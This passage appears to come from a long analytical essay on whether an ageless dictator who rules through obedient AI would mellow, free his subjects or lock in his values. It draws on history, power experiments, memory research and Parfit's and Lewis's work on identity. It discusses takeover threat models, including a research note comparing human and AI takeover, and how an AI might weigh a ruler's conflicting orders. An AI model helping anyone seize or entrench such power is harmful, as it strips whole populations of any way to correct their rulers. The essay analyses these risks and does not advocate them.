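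Francisco Franco's record is more mixed. His regime carried out most of its executions during and soon after the Spanish Civil War, when he was in his forties, and it was much less violent by the 1960s. But he was still willing to have people killed at 82. In September 1975, two months before he died, he rejected appeals for mercy from the Pope and others, and five men were shot.

A few famous cases can't establish the common claim that dictators become more paranoid with age, and it would be hard to separate the effects of age from those of long rule. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, diodio_yang, treats the claim as established by history but gives no evidence. An old dictator has often spent decades among flatterers, may be ill, and knows that his deputies are thinking about the succession. An ageless ruler with AI officials would still have flatterers, but he wouldn't have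 failing health or heirs impatient to replace him.

The historical record may also make mellowing look rarer than it is. Khrushchev eased Stalin's repression, and his colleagues removed him at 70. If rulers who soften are more likely to be removed, those who grow old in office will mostly be those who stayed harsh. A ruler whom nobody could remove could soften without that risk. Some people think such security would improve his values as well as his behaviour, but that claim is about the effects of power rather than age.

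### Gentler rule or release

If the ruler did become kinder, his first reforms would probably be to stop torture, empty the prisons and let people live as they like. He could do all this without giving up any power, because his AI would protect him as well in a permissive society as in a police state. The reforms would make his subjects far better off without bringing the regime any closer to ending.

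Different parts of agreeableness might push the ruler in different directions. Trust would make him more willing to give up power, since he would have to trust other people to use it. Compassion might not, because a ruler who loved his subjects could fear, perhaps rightly, that elections would bring back war or put someone worse in charge. After five hundred years in power, he might well see everyone else as a child and keep control out of kindness, as parents keep a toddler away from a road.

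Althaus and Baumann name five leaders of autocratic regimes who enacted relatively beneficial policies and seem to have had better characters than Hitler, Mao or Stalin. They differed a good deal in what they did with their power:

| Leader | What he did with his power |
|---|---|
| Juan Carlos I of Spain | Inherited Franco's powers in 1975 and backed a democratic constitution within three years |
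| Mikhail Gorbachev | Allowed competitive elections, then lost office when the Soviet Union broke up |
| Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore | Stepped down as prime minister after 31 years, but stayed in the cabinet for two more decades |
| Kemal Atatürk of Turkey | Remained president of a one-party state until he died |
| Marcus Aurelius | Shared the Roman throne with his adoptive brother and later his son, and ruled until he died |

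Five men chosen for their good records are not a fair sample, and they faced pressures that a world dictator would not. Still, of the five, only Juan Carlos clearly set out to replace personal rule with democracy and succeeded. The other four cases suggest that a fairly decent autocrat may reform his country, choose a capable successor or govern well for life without letting the people remove him.

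Kindness could even make the regime harder to end. A ruler who had become gentle might worry about reverting to his old self, or about who would take over if he died in an accident. To protect his subjects, he could give his AI permanent orders to keep them safe, fed and at peace under the system he had built. If he also gave up his power to revoke those orders, later generations would live under a milder government than the one he began with, but no ruler could release them from it.

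## Judging whether secure power would change the ruler's values

A ruler's temperament could stay the same for centuries while his values, the things he wants for their own sake, changed. A dictator who closes his prison camps because they cost too much, but still wants his enemies to suffer, has changed only his tactics. His values would change if he stopped wanting them to suffer, and that might happen without him becoming any warmer or more trusting.

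Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that absolute power corrupts absolutely, which suggests that any change would be for the worse. Some writers on AI disagree, and think power corrupts a ruler only while he can lose it. Much of the dispute concerns the ruler's extrapolated volition, meaning what he would want after learning more, thinking longer and becoming wiser. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the "CEV" in the titles of several essays on the subject, as a goal for AI in 2004. He meant the combined wishes of humanity, but the essays apply the idea to one person.

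### Why safety might improve him

The optimistic case begins with the modest claim that nearly everyone wishes others well more than they wish them ill. Powerful people may be somewhat worse than average, but most love their children, give to charity and direct their hostility at rivals rather than strangers. If such people do terrible things in office, their position must be much of the cause.

Rulers do harm partly out of fear. Most of the personalist rulers in the Geddes data faced exile, prison or death once they lost power, so they had good reason to arrest a possible rival on thin evidence. Rulers also do harm out of greed. King Leopold II of Belgium let his agents terrorise the people of the Congo because he wanted their rubber, whereas a ruler whose machines make everything gains nothing by exploiting anyone. Bad information does harm too. In 1959 the party chief of the Ryazan region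 promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production. The chief slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years, and he killed himself in disgrace. An honest AI adviser would have warned Khrushchev that the promise was absurd.

Kindness would also require very little sacrifice once he ruled the world. He could make each of his subjects richer than any past king by giving one order and a tiny share of his resources, so even a faint concern for strangers might be enough to make him do it.

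Optimists expect the ruler's values to improve, not just his behaviour. He would have centuries to reflect, an adviser who knew nearly everything, and critics who could condemn and ridicule him but not hurt him. They think values based on fear or false beliefs would gradually weaken. He could order the AI to flatter him, but he would remember giving the order, whereas people usually don't realise they are deceiving themselves. One version of this argument, published in 2026, includes an estimated 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome.

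That figure is a guess, as its author admits, and it depends mainly on another guess, that only 1 to 10% of the people likely to gain such power are extremely sadistic or lack empathy. It also doesn't measure the chance of release, since a world of happy subjects under a ruler who never gives up power would count as a good outcome.

Abundance would make it easier for a ruler to be generous, but no easier for him to free his subjects. He could give away houses, medicine and even planets and lose almost nothing, but supreme power would stay scarce, because he could not share it and still have it. To free his subjects, he would have to care more about their freedom than about his own position, or stop wanting the position.

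The argument also assumes that the ruler feels safe. By 1937 Stalin had defeated every serious rival in the party, yet within two years he had hundreds of thousands of people shot. An optimist can reply that Stalin still feared war and conspiracy, and that no ruler has ever been truly secure. That may be right, but a man who has suspected everyone for decades might continue to do so even if an AI system detected no threats.

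### What past rulers wanted

The case of Leopold II also supports the pessimists. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch, and his subjects did fairly well. In the Congo, which he owned personally until 1908, he answered to nobody, and millions of people died. He ruled both in the same years, and neither population threatened his life, so fear doesn't explain the difference. Optimists reasonably point to the Congo's rubber, but Leopold could take it by such deadly methods only because nobody there could stop him.

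A ruler who needs nothing from people may still treat them badly. American settlers had little use for Native Americans' labour and drove them off their land. A ruler with AI would not need his subjects' labour either, and might have plenty of land to spare. But he could design new creatures that pleased him more than his existing subjects did, and anyone he neglected would have no way to object.

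Deaths under dictatorships give each side some support, depending on which deaths one counts. Optimists point to famines, which killed far more people than malice did in some of the worst regimes, and which better advice could have prevented. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) counts only intentional mass killing, so it excludes accidental famines. It finds that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It defines fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The paper attributes about 174 million deaths, or 69% of the total from mass violence, to fanatical actors, though it calls many of its classifications uncertain.

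Both counts may be roughly right. Famines show what happens when a ruler doesn't know what his policies are doing, and massacres are better evidence of what he wants. If AI gave a ruler nearly perfect information and carried out whatever he ordered, disasters caused by ignorance would become rare, and his wishes would matter much more.

Those wishes did not always come from the pressures of office. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor, and Lenin was calling for a war of extermination in 1906. According to the report, such men built totalitarian states because they already held these beliefs. It is not obvious that they would have given them up if they had no longer needed to fight for power. However, none of them had three centuries of secure rule in which to reconsider.

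Rulers who inherited power and lived fairly easy lives would be a closer comparison. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) looked for such cases and thought that about half had been pretty good rulers, while nobles had gained control of the rest and turned them against the common people's interests. Even the good ones rarely gave up their thrones. The commenter's search was informal, and another commenter pointed out that people have obvious reasons to tell the story of "the good king deceived by his advisers" whether or not it is true.

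### Experiments on power

Psychologists have tested how power affects ordinary people by making some of them guards in mock prisons, and the role alone does not seem to make people cruel. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo assigned student volunteers to act as guards or prisoners. The guards became abusive, and he stopped the planned two-week experiment after six days. For decades, textbooks presented this as proof that a powerful role brings out cruelty. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) used the project's archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards in how to behave. When Reicher and Haslam ran a different prison study with the BBC in 2001, using 15 men, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

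In *Does Power Corrupt?* (Kipnis, 1972), students managed workers in another room. The workers were fictitious, so every manager saw the same output. Some managers could raise pay, transfer workers or fire them, while others could only persuade. Those with formal powers tried more often to influence the workers, valued their performance less and wanted to keep more distance from them. Nobody was threatening these managers, so the result suggests one way even secure power might harm a ruler's values: he may come to see his subjects' achievements as his own doing. But the study was small and brief, and belittling a worker is far from tyranny.

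Some better-known findings have not held up. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked people to write about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them, and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who had written about having power more often drew the E so that it looked backwards to anyone facing them. The researchers took this as a sign that power makes people worse at seeing other points of view. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole and colleagues, 2016), a joint project that repeated ten studies with more than 3,000 people, did not find the effect. Remembering power for a few minutes may be too weak a substitute for having it to show how power affects people.

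Experiments in which people hold real, if small, power over one another are more informative. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan et al., 2015), leaders decided how much money they and their followers would receive, and could choose options that paid them more but reduced the group's total. In the first study, with 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and more ways to enforce their will. A second study, with 240 participants, tracked leaders over time and found that honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

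*The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (Maner and Mead, 2010) gives the optimists their best experimental support. In most cases across five experiments, leaders worked for the group's goals. But leaders with a strong desire to dominate withheld useful information from the group and excluded its most skilled member when they might lose their position. If insecurity was the cause, a ruler whom nobody can replace would have less reason to suppress other people.

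The two results are compatible. Insecurity seems to make people who want to dominate behave worse, while a chance of personal gain can tempt leaders who have nothing to fear. A secure world dictator would face neither pressure, at least if the gain is money. But the experiments cannot show what a dictator would do with power he expected to keep for a thousand years, because the participants' power was temporary and an experimenter always had more authority than any "leader".

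### Equals and flatterers

Another optimistic argument relies on the ruler's wish for company rather than on his safety. Almost everyone wants to share experiences with other people, and to understand and be understood. A slave or a puppet can't satisfy this wish, because it requires someone who can surprise us, and who must therefore have a mind and some control over their own future. Even Genghis Khan, who might enjoy submission for two hundred years, might find it rather empty after a thousand. If the ruler kept this wish for long enough, it would pull him towards having equals, and hence towards sharing power.

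Knowledge of his subjects might have the same effect. It is harder to keep hating someone whose whole history one understands than to hate a stranger. According to this argument, the more a ruler learned about his subjects, the more his capacity to care for them would grow relative to his capacity to hate them.

Knowing people well does not always lead to loving them. Husbands and wives know each other very well, and many still divorce bitterly. A psychopath who learns more about people mainly learns how to exploit them, and a sadist who knows what his victim loves can hurt him more. The defence is that knowledge increases only the capacity for love, which people may not use, and that a few decades of marriage do not test what would happen over thousands of years. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the argument with no evidence from real lives, since nobody has lived that long.

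The ruler could also find companions without ever meeting his victims. Suppose he is a racist who lives among racist friends he has chosen. They might give him all the conversation he wanted while his AI kept everyone else behind a wall, and groups like this do not usually become tolerant by talking among themselves. After thousands of years without contact with other races, they might lose interest in racism and care about mathematics or literature instead. They might then notice interesting minds on the other side of the wall and invite them in. But they would have to look, and the ruler would have less reason to if he had artificial companions who never bored or contradicted him.

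Whether the ruler's values would change also depends heavily on the AI. Optimists imagine an honest adviser that politely points out when the ruler contradicts himself. But rulers have often preferred people who agree with them, and a dictator would not have to accept a machine that second-guesses him. He might reject it in his first week, before he had benefited from its criticism.

Even with an honest adviser, the ruler might never ask the right questions. People often examine their lives because something has gone wrong, and comfort removes that reason. Few of us would expect a three-year-old to become wise just because he had unlimited time, if he got whatever he asked for, met no difficulties unless he requested them, and kept the brain of a three-year-old unless he asked for a better one. A fifty-year-old ruler knows far more, but he might be no keener to have his opinions corrected.

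### What he would want after reflection

Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that if the ruler did reflect, with all the help he could want, the result would probably be good, even if he had done terrible things. In his view, a dictator buys off cronies, fakes elections and crushes rivals because anyone in his position has to, and probably takes little pleasure in it. He also has friends, people he loves and a sense of beauty that most humans share. If he no longer had to fight for his position, these ordinary attachments and tastes would shape most of what he did with the world.

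Habryka also argues that the climb to power selects mostly for competence, which a rough calculation can illustrate. Picking one president from about 110 million Russian adults means halving the field about 27 times. Habryka guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90% of people, and narrowing the field to the worst tenth takes only a little over three halvings. If he is right, ability, ambition and luck must account for nearly all the rest. But the calculation doesn't support his guess about Putin, and ruthlessness may be part of what makes someone competent at seizing power.

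He does not claim that every mind becomes good if it thinks for long enough. He would prefer a future shaped by Putin's values to one shaped by AI or animal values, or to an empty one. He would still rather have one shaped by his own values, or by a process that represented many people.

In several replies to Habryka, people question whether cruelty is only a means to an end. Some people enjoy frightening others, and no amount of safety or respect would replace that pleasure. Hatred can also work like a compulsion. Someone obsessed with an enemy may want him to suffer more, however much the enemy already suffers. He may also see that calm reflection would weaken his hatred and so let the enemy off, and would then reflect only in ways that preserved it. Habryka thinks this is more like a malfunction than something people would endorse, and puts the chance that Putin has a deep preference for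 torture at perhaps 3%.

*Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* is much gloomier. It guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would keep hurting others for no strategic reason even after they felt perfectly secure. Critics in the comments think far fewer would want large-scale suffering, as opposed to revenge on particular enemies. Nobody can measure this, so the wide range mostly reflects uncertainty.

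The same essay makes the more useful point that the same starting values could leave someone benevolent or monstrous, depending on whether he first gains perfect knowledge or complete control over his own mind. If Hitler gained the knowledge first, he might learn that Jews had not caused the things he blamed them for, and feel embarrassed. If he gained the control first, he might worry that learning would change him, and make his hatred permanent before he found out that it rested on a mistake.

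One commenter objects that Yudkowsky's proposal allows for this. It covers all the ways a person's reflection might go, and "spread" is its term for cases where they lead to different or unpredictable results. This may rescue the definition, but it doesn't help the dictator's subjects, because the ruler will learn things in only one of the many orders a theorist can consider.

A person's deepest wishes may also include cruelty that he regards as justice. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries. Some respondents agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever, chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. The share who gave all three answers was 11 to 14% in the United States, Britain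 and Pakistan, and 19 to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* mentions an earlier pilot in which 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed with a similar statement about creating hell for sinners.

If the survey divided its sample evenly, it had only about 180 people per country, so each figure could easily be wrong by about five percentage points. Recommending eternal torment in a questionnaire also has no consequences, and many of these people might refuse to impose it if they had the power. Some would presumably change their minds if they stopped believing in the religion that taught them about hell. But others might lose their faith and still feel that a just world has to contain a place of punishment.

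Fanatics are the least likely to start reflecting, because they regard doubt as wicked. A comment on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts them with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no doctrine to defend and would in principle be open to reflection and compromise. An AI-stabilised dictator could be either. One who only wanted to win might get bored once he had won, whereas a fanatic might see ruling forever as a duty.

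Abundance would not settle such differences. Althaus suggests that once nobody needs a job and everything is plentiful, people will argue less about how to make things affordable and more about what they want for its own sake. Abundance would remove a ruler's motive for persecuting unbelievers if he had done it because he needed their land, but not if he had done it for God.

Davidson (2025), in the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, shares Althaus and Baumann's worry about the kind of person who seizes power. He thinks an AI that took over would be less likely than such a person to be sadistic or vengeful, and he leans towards thinking its rule would be less bad, roughly the reverse of Habryka's preference. Part of his case is that the AI systems of early 2025 seemed kinder and more honest than people, but the incidents of 2026 make that harder to rely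 on.

However, the two disagree less than they seem to about the human ruler. Davidson accepts that callous people often do harm because it is useful to them, and that a man who already rules the world and has everything he wants would have less reason to do so. If that is right, many callous rulers would become less dangerous, but those who enjoy cruelty would not. Most rulers would probably fall somewhere between kindness and sadism, and be indifferent to people they never met. That is bad for anyone hoping for release, because an indifferent ruler could leave his subjects as they are for another century without hating them.

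### Freezing his values

So far we have assumed that the ruler's values can change, for better or worse. He could also freeze them, meaning that he takes a step that makes it practically impossible to release his subjects later. A ruler who would have freed his subjects after five hundred years might freeze his values in year five, so we should estimate the chance of freezing separately.

His motives need not be wicked. A devout man might want to make sure he never loses his faith. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* quotes an interview in which Holden Karnofsky describes someone who creates an AI to promote his religion, not to help him question or revise it. A conqueror might fear that his clever adviser will talk him into surrender. Someone who thinks his old friends have gone soft might not want to become like them.

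The ruler could guard against a later change of heart in several ways. If technology allowed, he could alter his brain so that certain wishes never changed, or remove his capacity for empathy, after which he would have no reason to want it back. He could order his AI to refuse any later command to free his subjects. He could also tell it to keep certain arguments, books and people away from him. This last method might work even if he never meant it to, because a ruler who sends away each person who upsets him can end up hearing only his own opinions.

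Optimists think a ruler is unlikely to freeze his values deliberately. It would be odd to give up freedom just after gaining more of it than anyone in history. Most people do not try to prevent themselves from ever changing their minds, and a ruler with a superintelligent adviser would surely ask for its opinion before he altered himself permanently. He also has little to gain, since he can keep acting on his values for as long as he likes them.

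These are good reasons to think that an ordinary person would not freeze his values on any given day. They are weaker for a zealot, who may not value the freedom to abandon his faith. People also bind themselves when they fear what they might later do. Monks take lifelong vows, and gamblers ask casinos to turn them away. But a monk can leave his order, and a casino ban does not alter the gambler's brain. Few people have ever been able to make a promise they could not break, so we don't know how many would make one.

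*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. In one study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago now.

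Critics object that the study mostly compares one group's predictions with another group's memories, and people may exaggerate how much they have changed. The researchers partly answered this by checking remembered changes in personality against a survey that had followed the same people for about a decade. The study may also underestimate how much change people expect. Someone who expects to change a lot but doesn't know in which direction may sensibly give his present score as his best guess, which would look like a prediction of no change.

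If the illusion is real, it could make a dictator more or less likely to lock in his values. If he thinks he has finished changing, he may see no harm in locking them in, since he expects to keep them anyway, but he may also see no need to. The danger might come when his AI honestly corrects him and explains that in three hundred years he will probably want very different things, which could frighten him into locking in the values he has now.

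Even a modest risk of freezing matters, because the ruler has to avoid it every year until he relents. Suppose that each year he has a small chance *r* of releasing his subjects and a small chance *f* of freezing, and that both stay constant. The chance that release comes first is about

*r* / (*r* + *f*)

If *r* is one in a thousand, release is practically certain in the long run as long as he never freezes. Adding a risk of freezing changes the result a great deal:

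| Yearly chance of freezing | Chance that release comes first |
|---|---|
| None | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% |

The risk would probably not be constant. He might be most tempted in his first few years, when he still remembered how nearly he had lost and had not yet got used to being safe. He would also know least about his new powers then, and be most likely to make a rash decision. If freezing had a 30% chance in total during those years and none afterwards, he would still eventually release his subjects in about 70% of cases. The slow improvements that optimists expect could take effect if he got through the early years without doing anything permanent.

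Partial safeguards are more likely than a complete freeze, but they also have problems. Commenters on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* discuss how a person might protect himself from changing for the worse. One commenter would keep a copy of his present self, and his later self would have to convince that copy before removing certain limits. Another would try each major change for a while, return to his earlier state, and use the record to decide whether to make the change again.

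Short trials would catch an obvious blunder but might miss slow drift. The commenters mention a thought experiment in which Gandhi accepts a series of small changes, each seemingly a reasonable trade, and ends up a murderer. Long trials would be better at catching such drift. But the same safeguard can also stop a ruler from changing for the better. A saved copy of a man who has just conquered the world may regard his gentler successor's wish to hold elections as the kind of corruption he wanted to prevent.

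### Which of his wishes the AI should obey

An AI's loyalty to a ruler does not settle which of his wishes it should follow when they conflict. Suppose that in his first year he says, "Never free them, even if I beg you to", and in his four-hundredth he orders free elections. The AI has to disobey one of these orders. The argument about freezing assumes that a loyal AI would keep obeying the first, even after the ruler had changed his mind.

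| What the AI obeys | What it does in year 400 |
|---|---|
| His latest order | Holds the elections |
| His latest order, if he repeats it for a year | Holds them a year later, unless he changes his mind |
| His first order | Refuses |
| Any order that a saved copy of his younger self approves | Probably refuses |
| What it predicts he would want after long reflection | Depends on the prediction, and it might have acted centuries earlier |

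If an AI always obeyed the latest order, the ruler could not freeze his values by command, since he could cancel any instruction by giving another. He could still freeze them by altering his brain or shutting out arguments. The AI would also carry out any order he gave in a rage, including an order to alter his brain.

The AI could obey the wishes the ruler would have after reflection, but there may be no definite set of them. It could go by what he would say after five minutes' thought, after five days, or after it had taught him a great deal. If it teaches him, it has to choose where to start, and different lessons might leave him with different values. One AI adviser might lead him towards liberal democracy while another, just as honest, led him towards Confucianism or Christianity. The people who trained the AI would then have strongly influenced what the ruler eventually wanted, perhaps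 without his noticing.

A more cautious design would obey most orders at once, but if an order had permanent effects that the ruler might not understand, the AI would explain them, wait, and ask him again. Many people who work on AI safety would want an obedient AI to do this, and it would reduce the risk that he froze his values in a passing mood. But giving up power would also be permanent, since he could not take back his weapons and his AI after handing them to an elected government. An AI that made him think for a year before removing his own empathy would also make him wait a year before giving up power, and he might change his mind in that time.

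## Judging what centuries of life do to memory and identity

This report has so far treated the ruler as one man whose wishes might change. After a thousand years, he might not be the same man in any useful sense. He might remember nothing of the coup, the enemies he beat or the people he did it for. Someone new would then hold power, and the regime would face the succession problem that troubled past totalitarian regimes, even though its ruler had not died.

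### What people remember for decades

Forgetting is quick at first and then slows down. In 1984 the psychologist Harry Bahrick tested more than 700 people who were studying Spanish or had studied it up to fifty years earlier. They forgot much of their Spanish in the first three to six years, then kept most of the rest for about another 25 years, even though few used it.

People partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, so remembering an event often does not preserve it. The morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch asked students how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later, they asked 44 of the students again. A quarter got every main detail wrong, and many were sure of their new version.

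An experiment on rats suggests how this might happen. Karim Nader and colleagues (2000) taught rats to fear a tone, played it again a day later, and then gave them a drug that stops the brain making new proteins. These rats lost much of their fear, but rats that got the drug without hearing the tone again kept it. Recalling the memory had apparently made it unstable, so the brain had to store it again. Attempts to show the same effect in people have had mixed results.

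A ruler who retold the story of his coup every year would probably still remember a version of it after three hundred years, but that version might come more from his speechwriters than from what happened.

Nobody has lived long enough to show what happens to a memory after two centuries, and biologists still disagree about how one lasts even fifty years. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, notes that most of the brain's proteins last no more than months. Francis Crick proposed that a protein carrying a chemical mark could put the same mark on each new neighbour, so the pattern would survive after every original molecule was gone. If that is right, the ordinary replacement of molecules need not erase a ruler's memories. But a treatment that kept his brain young by replacing old cells might erase them, unless the new cells could copy what the old ones stored.

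### Would his brain fill up?

A thousand-year-old might also forget because he had run out of room for new memories. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated how much a normal adult has learned and still retains. He used experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music, then took tests that could detect even vague memories. Comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material separated memory from good guessing. According to Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, people retained about two bits per second whatever the material. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Over a lifetime that comes to somewhat more than a billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes.

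Landauer tested people minutes to days after they learned the material, and did not test skills such as riding a bicycle. Merkle thinks the figure is accurate only to within a factor of ten. It is also an estimate of how much people remember, which may be far less than they could remember.

Other researchers have tried to estimate the upper limit by counting synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, compared pairs of rat synapses that joined the same two cells and so had the same history. The synapses in each pair were almost the same size, which suggests that the brain sets synapse size precisely. The team calculated that a synapse can have at least 26 distinguishable strengths, enough to store 4.7 bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, round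 this to five and multiply it by the number of synapses in a human brain. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* uses a higher synapse count and divides the result by ten, on the assumption that the brain stores things redundantly.

| Estimate | What it measures | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer | What an adult remembers | About 1 billion |
| Zheng and Meister | The most anyone could memorise in 100 years, at 10 bits a second without sleep | About 30 billion |
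| Zheng and Meister | Upper limit from 100 trillion synapses | About 500 trillion |
| *Grandmother cells* | Capacity of 1,000 trillion synapses, allowing for redundancy | About 1,000 trillion |

Memorising ten bits a second for a thousand years would use less than 0.1% of Zheng and Meister's upper limit on the brain's capacity, but the brain may already be using the spare room. They suggest that it could use very wasteful methods of storage, because its capacity is about 10,000 times what it needs. If it uses 10,000 bits of capacity for every bit it remembers, it has room for only 50 billion. A man who memorised at that maximum rate of ten bits a second, day and night, would fill it in about 160 years. At Landauer's rate, for sixteen hours a day, he would take about 1,200 years. If the brain uses only ten bits of capacity for each bit it remembers, these times become roughly 160,000 and 1.2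 million years.

So a ruler's memory might fill up during a long reign, or it might never fill up. The synapse counts could also be the wrong measure, since some researchers, including Cook, suspect that cells store memories elsewhere. *Graceful forgetting* (2025) lists several other candidates, some with potentially much larger capacity.

*Graceful forgetting* also argues that a larger memory takes more effort to search, and that much of what it holds is not worth keeping. Landauer speculated that people retrieve facts so flexibly because they have far more capacity than they use. If he was right, a ruler's recall would become less flexible long before his memory was full.

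### Methuselah in office

The philosopher David Lewis described a life of this kind in *Survival and Identity* (1976). His Methuselah lives for 969 years, as in the Bible, and new memories crowd out old ones. At 100 he still remembers his childhood, but at 200 he has hardly any memories from before he was 70. His opinions, character and ambitions fade in the same way, and he learns not to set goals too far ahead.

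Lewis wanted to say that Methuselah literally becomes a different person. In his theory, a person is a series of momentary stages, each linked to all the others by ties such as memory and character. Because these links weaken gradually, Lewis picked an arbitrary limit of 137 years on how long one person can last. Methuselah's life therefore contains many overlapping persons, such as one running from his 100th year to his 237th and another from his 101st to his 238th. There is no particular day on which one person replaces the next.

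Many philosophers find this hard to believe. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) defends the more common view that a future person can be you even without a direct link to you, and argues that Lewis's account leads to absurdities.

In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit replied to Lewis with a distinction that makes the two views easier to compare. He starts from direct psychological relations, such as those between an experience and the memory of it, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between the different times at which a person shows a lasting character trait. Connectedness means that these relations hold directly between two times in a person's life, and it comes in degrees. Continuity is an overlapping chain of these relations, with enough of them in every link. The ruler at 1,000 might be continuous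 with the man who took power at fifty, because he was strongly connected to himself from each year to the next, but he might not be connected to that man at all.

Continuity is enough to make him the same person on the usual view. It tells us little about what he would do, however, because the last link in a chain need not resemble the first. For predicting whether he would still want to rule, connectedness is more useful, and that depends on how forgetting slows down. Suppose half the links to the founder survive after fifty years. If they go on halving every fifty years, about one in a million is left after a thousand. But if the share remaining after *t* years is

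1 / (1 + *t*/50)

then half are again left after fifty years, but almost 5% after a thousand. Bahrick's results fit a slowing curve better than steady halving, at least for Spanish. A ruler who kept 5% of his links might still remember why he had seized power.

Different kinds of psychological link may also fade at different speeds. The ruler could lose his memories of events while his character, much of which seems to last, stayed roughly the same. His later selves might then remember as little of the founder as his great-grandchildren would, but still be as cold as he was.

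### Successors in the same body

A thousand-year life is long enough for seven of Lewis's persons in succession. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that human immortality might help to stabilise the world's values, because fewer new generations would arrive to change them. The Methuselah case weakens that suggestion, since one man's values could drift over the centuries, replacing some of the change that new generations bring now.

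But the ruler's later selves would differ from a successor like Khrushchev, who had to outmanoeuvre rivals and had his own reasons to attack Stalin's record. They would face no rivals and would have spent their whole existence giving orders to obedient machines. Even real successors seldom free anyone at once, since most regimes survive a dictator's death in office.

Suppose each of the seven had a 5% chance of freeing his subjects. If the chances were independent, there would be about a 30% chance that at least one of them would do so. But the chances would be far from independent, because each successor would inherit his tastes and habits from the one before, so if the first six were content to rule, the seventh probably would be too.

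After centuries in power, a dictator who felt no connection to the earlier self who built the prison camps might find it easier to denounce him, as Khrushchev denounced Stalin in 1956, because he wouldn't feel that he was confessing. But his subjects might still want to try him for his earlier self's crimes, which would give him a reason to cling to power even though he couldn't remember committing them.

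The AI would also need a rule for deciding whether the person giving it orders was still the founder. Langton's *Identity and Immortality* lists several things that might make someone the same person over time, including bodily continuity, recognition by other people and psychological continuity. An AI that went by the founder's body would obey him at any age. One that compared his mind with a record of how it was at the start might decide, around year 300, that he was an impostor. The founder would probably prefer the bodily test for his own safety but the psychological test for the sake of his cause.

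Parfit argues that it cannot be irrational to care less about one's distant future if less of one's present hopes, loves and ideals will survive into it. A ruler who agreed might do less to stay in charge for five hundred years, since a near-stranger would get the benefit. He might also do more to restrict what that stranger could do. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his future estates to the peasants. The nobleman fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. A dictator could use his AI in the same way to stop his later self from giving up power.

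### Forgetting and release

Some of a ruler's reasons for holding on to power would surely weaken as he forgot them. He might have seized power to destroy a rival party or avenge a brother. After four centuries, he might not recognise the party's name or remember his brother's face. Keeping millions of people under guard over a quarrel he couldn't remember would seem pointless.

However, feelings can outlast the memories that caused them. Justin Feinstein and colleagues (2010) showed sad film clips to five patients with severe amnesia. The patients soon forgot the clips but went on feeling sad. The study followed them for only minutes, so it can't show that a grudge would outlast its cause by centuries. It does show that people can feel an emotion without knowing why, and a dictator who did could easily find somebody new to blame.

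Habits are even more durable. Brain surgery in 1953 left Henry Molaison unable to form new memories of events. He still got better over several days at tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, although each day he thought he was trying it for the first time. Similarly, a ruler could forget why he decided to imprison dissidents and still sign the order every morning.

A man who took power at fifty and is now 1,000 has spent 95% of his life as a dictator. He may no longer remember losing an argument to an equal or living under a government he did not control. All his subjects would have been born under his rule, so none of them could tell him from memory what life was like before it.

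He could still read about it. The founders of the United States admired the Roman republic, which they knew through reading because it had fallen some 1,800 years before. But they were looking for a way to govern a new country and limit their rulers, and a contented dictator would have less reason to read about the past.

Forgetting therefore removes some of the dictator's motives for ruling without adding any motive to give up power. If he rules because of a grievance, forgetting it might be enough to make him stop, especially if he finds ruling a chore. But if he rules because he always has, he could carry on after forgetting everything that once justified it.

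Robin Hanson gives another reason to expect a long-lived mind to become set in its habits. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a future economy run by "ems", software copies of human brains. Their hardware need not age, but Hanson still expects old ems to become inflexible. He compares them to large computer programs, which get harder to modify as programmers add to them. A mind that has spent a century adapting to one set of tasks may find it hard to learn another, and he thinks employers would replace it with a younger copy.

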